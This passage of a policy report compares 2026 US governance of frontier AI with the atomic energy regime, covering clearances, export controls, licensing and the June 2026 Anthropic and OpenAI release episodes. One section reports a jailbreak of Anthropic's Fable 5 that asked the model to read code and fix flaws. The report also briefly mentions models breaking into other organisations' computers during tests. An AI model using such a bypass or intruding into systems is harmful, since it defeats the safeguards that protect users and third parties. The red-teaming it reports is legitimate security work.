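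The partnerships in 4(c) are for "willing" companies, but the expert reserve in 5(b) may be less voluntary than it looks. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) points out that nothing explains how the reserve will work, and asks whether companies that want defence contracts might come to be expected to join.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two former officials' assessments of the memorandum. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. Vinh Nguyen, previously the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is managing a dependence it did not choose: "The national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own." Nguyen reads the contract clauses and the preference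 for several vendors as ways to gain leverage over companies that the government cannot outbuild.

### Which way the technology moves

The nuclear laboratories developed the technology and then passed it to industry. Scientists at Oak Ridge proposed the pressurised-water reactor, now the most common kind in power stations. The Navy had it developed for submarines, and in 1957 the Commission and a Pittsburgh utility opened the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which used the same type of reactor. Private companies did a lot of the engineering, above all DuPont, which designed and built the Hanford works, but the government paid for the work and kept the results.

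Companies develop frontier AI, and agencies adapt it. Los Alamos, for example, will get two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in addition to OpenAI's model. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them on Nvidia's commercial platform, according to NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

Government support for AI goes back to the 1950s, when the Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, an early neural network. Federal grants also supported much of the academic research that companies later drew on. AI resembles other American industries that grew out of public science in this way. The present laboratories are still private, because the government paid for research that anyone could read, and companies then spent their own money turning it into frontier models.

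### The scores for laboratories

| Subject and date | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | 4 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1955 | 3 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1970 | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | 1 | 0 |

For atomic energy, the score for practice is based on the state's share of research and development. The score for law drops to 3 in 1955 because the 1954 Act let companies own large reactors under licence, including ones for testing. Hardly any company-owned reactors existed yet, so the score for practice stays at 4. By 1970 General Electric and Westinghouse had substantial reactor laboratories of their own, though weapons research was still entirely the state's.

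Frontier AI scores 1 in law for 2026 because Genesis is an official programme to develop AI at state laboratories, and companies join it by choice. Trump's order doesn't require anything of the companies that train frontier models, or tell the Department of Energy to train one. It does bind the department, so someone could argue for a 2. The 2024 recommendation scores 0 because it was advice to Congress.

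The score of 0 in practice does not depend on the details of the computing estimate. Even if the department finished Solstice tomorrow and used every large public machine to train a single frontier model, the state's share would probably be below a tenth, for a score of 1.

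## Security clearances and the exclusion of foreigners

Contractors hired most of the people who worked on atomic energy, but the government decided which of them could see its secrets. A physicist hired by the University of California to work at Los Alamos could not do secret work there without a Q clearance, the Atomic Energy Commission's authorization to see Restricted Data.

### Character, associations and loyalty

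The personnel rule is in section 10 of the 1946 Act, which the U.S. Congress passed as *An Act For the development and control of atomic energy*. To get a production contract, a research agreement or a licence, a company or university had to agree in writing not to give any individual access to Restricted Data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had decided that giving the person access would not endanger the common defence or security.

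A broader rule covered the Commission's own employees. Except in an emergency, the Commission could not employ anyone, even a driver who would never see secret information, until the FBI had investigated and reported on them.

FBI agents checked records and interviewed neighbours and former employers, but the Commission decided whether to grant clearance. The Act did not define a bad association, set a deadline, or give the applicant a hearing. The Commission later set up hearings under its own rules.

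Construction workers came and went quickly at the Commission's sites, so the number of people investigated was much larger than the workforce at any one time, and had reached several hundred thousand by the mid-1950s. In 1952 Congress moved the routine cases to the Civil Service Commission, which handled federal hiring, and left the FBI with the most sensitive posts.

The law did not treat losing a clearance as a punishment. A physicist who lost one could still teach or do unclassified research, but could not go to a competitor, because the same Commission controlled all the secret work in the country.

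### The Oppenheimer hearing

The best-known test of the system was the case of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and chaired the Commission's scientific advisers until 1952. His wife and brother had been Communists, and in 1943 he had lied to Army security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. The Commission reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance.

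In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the senior aide to Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets. In December the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance and sent him a list of charges, which included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He refused to resign and asked for a hearing.

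A three-member board heard about forty witnesses in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so they could not see some of the documents used against him. The FBI also tapped his telephone and passed reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the Commission agreed by four votes to one. Henry Smyth, who had written the Smyth Report, dissented. The clearance would have expired the next day anyway, along with Oppenheimer's consulting contract.

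The Commission had known most of the damaging facts in 1947. By 1954 Oppenheimer had opposed a weapon the President wanted, and different people were making the decision. The test in the Act was loose enough to support either result. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the process was unfair and broke the Commission's own rules.

### A lighter clearance for industry

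The 1954 Act allowed companies to build reactors, and their engineers needed reactor data that was still secret. Fully investigating every engineer would have been slow and expensive, so in 1955 the Commission began to offer an L clearance, which gave access to the less sensitive Restricted Data. The clearance required a check of government files but no interviews with neighbours. Hundreds of companies obtained permits to use this data.

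### The cutoff of Britain

Section 10 also forbade any exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy. The ban would last until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed, which it never did. Information about weapons was already Restricted Data, and the Act contained no exception for allies.

The Act harmed Britain most. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in a private memorandum to continue full collaboration after the war. Few members of Congress knew about this agreement when they passed the Act. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. The Soviet Union, which Congress feared most, had already tested one in August 1949 with the help of spies.

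One of those spies was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. The Americans had admitted him on Britain's assurance. He confessed in January 1950, during talks about closer cooperation, and the talks failed.

*An Act To amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as amended* (1951) slightly loosened the restrictions on sharing atomic information with other countries. The Commission could now share data on refining ore, developing reactors and producing fissile material, but not on designing weapons. The commissioners had to agree unanimously and be satisfied with the other country's security. The President had to approve each arrangement in writing, after written advice from the National Security Council, and Congress's atomic energy committee had to receive thirty days' notice.

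The 1954 Act allowed broader agreements. In 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress let the government share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. In practice this meant Britain, which had been shut out for twelve years and had built its own weapons in that time.

### A thousand researchers

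The draft AI Restricted Data clause would make training methods secret as well as weights, so nearly every researcher at a frontier AI company would need a clearance. The rule on other nations would also divide companies internally. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its researchers there could no longer discuss training methods with colleagues in California.

The number of people who could keep working depends mainly on citizenship. The 1946 Act did not require citizenship, and several leading atomic scientists were immigrants who had become citizens. Today the government grants full clearances only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions.

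As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. This is the best figure available, and companies don't publish their own. Many of these researchers are probably citizens by now, but nobody knows how many. In CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top American doctoral programmes in AI said they planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. Not everyone who planned to apply will have become a citizen, so 74 percent is better treated as a ceiling on the share who have.

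Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 700 of them foreign-born. (This slightly overstates the foreign-born share, because the 70 percent includes some Americans who studied abroad.) If a quarter of the 700 are citizens, the company has 475 citizens, including the 300 born in the United States. If investigators finish 80 percent of the citizens' cases within a year, they finish 380. If the government approves 95 percent of those, it clears 361 people and refuses 19.

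| Share of the foreign-born who are citizens | At work on day one, with a grace period | After a year, with a grace period | After a year, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 475 | 456 | 361 |
| One half | 650 | 624 | 494 |
| Three quarters | 825 | 792 | 627 |

The grace period copies a clause in the 1946 Act that let people whom the Army had already cleared keep their access while the FBI investigated them. Without a grace period, hardly anyone could work on the first day, because few AI researchers hold clearances. The government has never checked most of these people, so Congress would have to be more generous than in 1946 even to reach the middle columns.

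The assumptions about investigations may be optimistic. Standard checks can take months or even years, and nearly half of top researchers come originally from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Investigators would have trouble checking the early lives of naturalised citizens from China, and might refuse many of them because they have family there. If the government let foreigners apply on the same terms as citizens, as the 1946 text allowed, the company would lose far fewer people.

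### What AI companies and the government do now

No American law requires a clearance for work on frontier AI. Some company staff hold one because their employers sell to the government. When OpenAI agreed to install a model at Los Alamos, for example, it said researchers with clearances would advise on safety. The Pentagon, during its dispute with Anthropic, described the company's foreign employees, including some from China, as a risk. Anthropic replied by pointing to its cleared personnel, according to Particle News' *Anthropic Rebuts Pentagon in New Filings as DoD Reasserts Risk Label*. These clearances protect the government's secrets, and nobody needs one to work on a company's own models.

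The companies have built up private security instead. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026) describes a building at Meta that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter. Anthropic vets its staff, limits their access and monitors them for insider risks. It has warned investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and that OpenAI hired 22, up from nine.

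These measures have not always worked. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of trying to record private conversations. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, a Justice Department statement reposted by CFW (2026), says the engineer hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI's staff found it about two days later. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) adds that agents made the arrest days before the engineer was due to take a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

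NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security, lists personnel vetting among the assistance that agencies may give willing companies. In California, where most of the leading companies are based, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature of the inquiry and provide a copy of the report on request. A witness told the Senate that this law can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. Federal vetting could avoid this problem. Just Security suggests that federal investigators could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. The company would then make the decision that the Commission made under the 1946 Act.

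### The deemed-export rule

Export law already limits what some foreign employees may see. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). At an AI company, the rule affects employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Suppose three researchers are about to test whether an unreleased model can help design a biological weapon, and the model's answers may include controlled technology. The first is a Chinese citizen with permanent residency and needs no licence. The second is British, on a work visa, and may qualify for an exception for partner countries. The third is Chinese, also on a work visa, and has no such exception, so the company must get a licence before this researcher can do the controlled work. If the model's answers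 fall under the stricter rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

Most AI research never involves such material, so most foreign staff can work normally. That would change if the government placed controls on a model itself, as it did for eighteen days in June 2026, when an order on two Anthropic models shut out the company's own foreign employees. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, describes a block on all foreign nationals, which applied to British engineers as much as Chinese ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that a company might break such a control if its internal tools automatically pass a foreign employee's requests to the model.

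### Theft and talent

Supporters of vetting can point to real thefts. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts for taking more than 2,000 pages of secrets about the company's AI systems, including its chips, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*. Tromblay (2025) considers insiders the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage. Fox News quotes a security specialist who objects that the government leaves companies to pay for their own defence against foreign states. FBI investigators can also consult intelligence files that no company can see.

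Excluding foreigners is harder to defend as a way to stop theft. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos. A citizenship rule would have stopped only Fuchs, because the other three, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were Americans born in New York. Wartime checks were hastier than those under the 1946 Act, so a proper investigation might have caught some of the four. Neither a citizenship rule nor a background investigation protects against hackers who steal model weights from abroad.

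The case against strict vetting is that researchers can leave. In 1947 a nuclear physicist who disliked the FBI's questions could not easily do the same work elsewhere, but an AI researcher can join a laboratory in London, Paris or Beijing, and one who goes to Beijing takes the knowledge that the vetting was supposed to protect. Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on a 2025 list of leading AI start-ups, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). After the June order, OpenAI's strategy chief told staff that the company had argued to the government that American leadership depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Suspicion alone may put people off. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of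 university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

Both sides could accept strict vetting for a few people. RAND, a research organisation, has described five levels of security for AI laboratories, the highest of which should withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. Its lead researcher on the subject, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full weights, so the harshest rules would affect only small groups. Just Security proposes checking only immigration status and government watch lists for most staff, with something close to a government investigation for those who could copy the weights.

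This seems clearly better than a citizenship rule for protecting weights. It would not protect training methods, because hundreds of researchers need to know them to do their jobs. A government that also wanted to keep the methods secret would again have to clear almost everyone, with losses like those in the table.

### The scores for people

| Subject and date | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
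| Atomic energy, 1946 | 4 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1955 | 4 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1970 | 4 | 3 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, peak in June 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | 1 | 1 |

Atomic energy still scores 4 in law because access to Restricted Data always required an official investigation, though the investigation for an L clearance was less thorough. By 1970 civilian companies could hire many of their engineers without asking the Commission, because much reactor work no longer involved secrets. These scores cover only the clearance rule; the ban on exchange with other nations would score lower from 1955, because the 1954 Act allowed agreements with allies.

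The score in law is 1 at the end of 2024 because the companies' July 2023 promises to the White House concern which employees may see unreleased weights. Those promises did not count towards the score for information. The score in law stays at 1 in December 2026 because of NSPM-11's offer of help. The score in practice rises to 1 because the leading companies now have the kind of insider protection the White House asked for. They may well have built it for their own reasons, so a 0 is also defensible.

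The June order was binding but temporary, and it covered only one company's models. Anthropic obeyed it, so the peak score is 2 in both columns. The deemed-export rule does not raise the December 2026 score because it protects listed technology in every industry rather than frontier AI specifically. Someone who thinks the tests run at AI companies regularly produce controlled information could give a 2 in law.

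## Licences to build, release and use

Permission, the last of the five controls, comes from section 7 of the 1946 Act, which required a licence for every practical use of atomic energy outside research and medicine.

### The ninety-day wait

When the Commission judged that a new peaceful use had become practical, it had to write a report on the use's probable social, political, economic and international effects, and the President had to pass the report to Congress. The Commission then had to wait ninety days before licensing the use. Adjournments of more than three days did not count towards the ninety, so the wait could last much longer than three months. The Commission did not need Congress's approval and could license the use unless Congress passed a law against it in that time.

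Applicants had to show that their purpose was worth the fissile material it would consume and that they could meet the Commission's safety standards. They also had to share technical data so that other companies could enter the field. The Commission had to refuse or restrict any licence that might help to create a monopoly. It could not license a foreign government or anyone whose licence would endanger the common defence and security.

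Nobody received a licence for a power reactor under section 7 in the eight years before Congress replaced the Act. The section kept a private industry from starting before Congress had thought about it.

### Reactor licences after 1954

The 1954 Act let a power company apply for a permit to construct a reactor and later for a licence to operate it. The Act excluded companies under foreign ownership or control. The applicant described the site, the design, its finances and technical skills, and possible accidents. To get the construction permit, it had to give the Commission reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run safely at that site. To get the operating licence, it had to show that it had built what it promised and that the finished plant was safe.

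Anyone whose interests the reactor might affect could demand a hearing, take part in it, and appeal to a federal court. In 1957 Congress made the Commission hold a public hearing on every power reactor, even if nobody objected, and publish the advice of its committee of outside safety experts.

The best-known objection concerned a reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit, which a group of companies applied to build in 1956. The safety experts doubted that anyone yet knew enough to say it could run safely there, but the Commission issued a construction permit anyway and put off the final judgement until the operating licence. Trade unions with members in the area, including the United Auto Workers, objected. They lost before the Commission, won in the appeals court in 1960, and lost seven to two in the Supreme Court in 1961. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, warned that once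 a company had spent millions on a reactor, neither the company nor the Commission would want to abandon it. The reactor started up in 1963, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

Congress had carried over one idea from section 7, that the Commission could issue a full commercial licence only after finding that a type of reactor had practical value. The Commission never made that finding for power reactors, so it licensed them all as research and development, including large ones that sold electricity to the public, until Congress dropped the requirement in 1970.

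### Three gates for a model

A licensing law for frontier AI could require permission before training, before release, and for each customer.

To get a permit to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, a company would have to tell an AI Commission where the chips are, how it will protect the weights, what it expects the model to be able to do, and which test results would lead it to stop training. The Commission might divide the run into four stages of 5 × 10^25 operations and require tests after each one. Reactor designers could calculate a good deal of a reactor's behaviour in advance, but AI developers, who can predict a larger model's average error fairly well, can't predict which dangerous skills it will have. The Commission would therefore have to rely on provisional findings, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for the Lake Erie reactor. Justice Douglas's warning that money already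 spent makes a licence harder to refuse would also apply to a billion-dollar training run.

A release licence would depend on tests of the finished model. It would have to cover the safeguards as well as the weights, because a company can sell the same weights with strong filters or weak ones. Deciding who may object would be harder than it was for reactors, which have neighbours, because a model that can break into software could harm a bank on another continent. Revoking the licence would work only for models that stay on the company's own computers.

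Licensing customers would be closest to the 1946 text, which covered use, but AI has far more users than atomic energy did. If an official spent five minutes on each of 100 million users, the reviews would take more than 8 million hours, or a year's work for over 4,000 people. A workable system would license organisations rather than individual users, and would probably require licences only for versions with few safeguards.

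The US government has never required companies to get permission before training a model. The 2023 executive order only required them to report large training runs. But in June 2026 the government improvised versions of both the release licence and the customer licence.

### Executive Order 14409

Before then, the government had tested new models by agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major models before and after their release. An early draft of the 2026 order proposed ninety days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House scrapped it in May amid an internal dispute.

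Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies sixty days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles codes and electronic spying, would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government would get access before the trusted partners did, so the public might wait more than 30 days.

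Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they can still use other laws, and section 5 preserves every power the departments already had.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and the public cannot comment on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. The Atomic Energy Commission also set and applied its own standards,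 but from 1957 it had to publish its outside experts' advice.

### The Commerce Department's letter

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

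At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or making it available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

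Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to bar every foreign national from a product.

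Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found three new steps in this reasoning:

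- The department apparently treated a model itself as controlled technology, while the 2025 rule had covered only weights.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that remote use of software was not one.
- It used a regulation about particular countries to require licences for the whole world.

Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter and before its legal grounds were public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. But a control on weights, which fits export law best, would hardly affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. To reach those users, the department had to count remote use as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to let the department do this, which suggests that many members thought it did not already have the power. The order's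 legal basis therefore looks weakest for remote use, where the order had the most effect.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended two and a half weeks later, which probably left little for a court to decide. On 18 June Representative Liccardo wrote to Lutnick that this new use of export law raised important questions for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

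### Two accounts of the bypass

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5.

David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

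Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak was narrow and consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new models.

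Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of joint review, reported that three less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company.

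On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument about this jailbreak is stronger than the government's. Its tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing comparable. But officials may have feared that a harmless jailbreak was a sign that somebody would find a harmful one. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than almost any human expert. That risk would have been a reason to demand better safeguards, but it is harder to see why it required cutting off Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who might have been helping to build them.

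### OpenAI's approved customers

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a few government-approved partners. The company had been discussing the model with officials for about a month. No American administration had previously asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

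OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a stronger role for officials, who received names from OpenAI, gave feedback and had to clear customers. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want it to become the long-term default.

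Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability by OpenAI's own standards. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, examined the models further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.

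On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved a general launch of GPT-5.6. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. GPT-5.6 became available to everyone on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

### How the controls ended

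Lutnick relaxed the Anthropic order on 26 June, the day OpenAI's preview opened. His second letter lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls remained for everyone else. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. For four days, Mythos 5 had a real customer licensing system, with a list of permitted users and penalties for supplying anyone else abroad or any other foreign person.

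On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the wrong people would obtain them. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

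DW reports that Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, linked the decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security problems proactively. The company's own list has four commitments:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, before broad release;
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
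- to provide staff and computing for joint research;
- to work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

These commitments bind only Anthropic, as the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes. The episode gave nobody a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal in future.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told reporters that the framework the June order called for was complete by the 1 August deadline. The official said it was not classified, but that the White House did not broadcast every unclassified document, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with a larger group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

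The public knows about the framework through people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers models whose weights are private, whose abilities are state of the art, and which pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risks". Officials from several agencies share the review. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, the framework affects use inside a company as well as release, although participation is voluntary.

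The framework exempts models with published weights, as the 2025 export rule did. These include the Chinese models that most worry Washington, though it could not have tested them before release anyway. Nolan also found that smaller developers worried customers would prefer "government-approved" private models. The 1946 Act required the Commission to refuse licences that might foster a monopoly, but the framework is not known to include a similar safeguard.

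Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Representative Lori Trahan objected to the choice of agencies, and her bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put frontier AI under open, civilian-led oversight instead of leaving it to the national security agencies. Scientists made much the same objection to the May-Johnson bill in 1945, and Congress accepted their objection. In 2026 an executive order gave the National Security Agency the deciding role without a vote.

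### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump gathered the heads of the AI industry at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It commits the companies to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

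The accord followed a summer in which several companies' models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stay with self-regulation. The accord's text mentions future laws or regulations, so the signatories cannot treat it as a promise that none will come.

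The accord gives the government no power over a release. A company that broke its promises would not be fined, but it would face embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly White House.

### Whether a company can decline

Many critics think the voluntary system is a licensing system in practice. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from older laws. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, describes it as informal licensing without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The White House replies that companies can decline.

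If the critics are right, a company that declined could reasonably expect the government to stop its release. The events of June support the critics. By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and when it refused, they cut off access for all foreigners. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted restrictions it openly disliked. Its managers very likely had Anthropic's experience in mind, although they also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

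The evidence since July is thinner. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, but it may have done so willingly. No developer is publicly known to have openly refused the 30-day review, so it is unclear whether the government would punish a developer that did or let it go ahead. The Congressional Research Service evidently considers refusal a real possibility, since it lists refusal by major developers as a weakness of the framework.

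Critics who call the system "licensing" also credit it with a protection it lacks. A company that met the published conditions for a reactor licence could operate, and the Commission needed grounds to stop it.

| | Reactor licence after 1954 | Letter of 12 June 2026 | August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standard | Published rules | No technical standard | Classified threshold and unpublished terms |
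| Who decides | Atomic Energy Commission | Secretary of Commerce | National Security Agency designates models, several agencies review them |
| Chance to object | Hearing, then the courts | None before it took effect | None known |
| Acting without permission | Criminal penalties | Criminal and civil penalties | No penalty |

If the report of prior approval is correct, Anthropic got the government's consent to release Fable 5 and lost most of the benefit three days later. The company has asked for something closer to the 1954 system. It accepted in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay shortly before, which included protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models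 on and off, Congress must set standards and a procedure.

The critics are therefore right about June and early July, when two leading companies could not freely sell their newest models, but they have not shown that this has been true since.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes far beyond licensing. Reason, a libertarian magazine, described it in November in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* The bill would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

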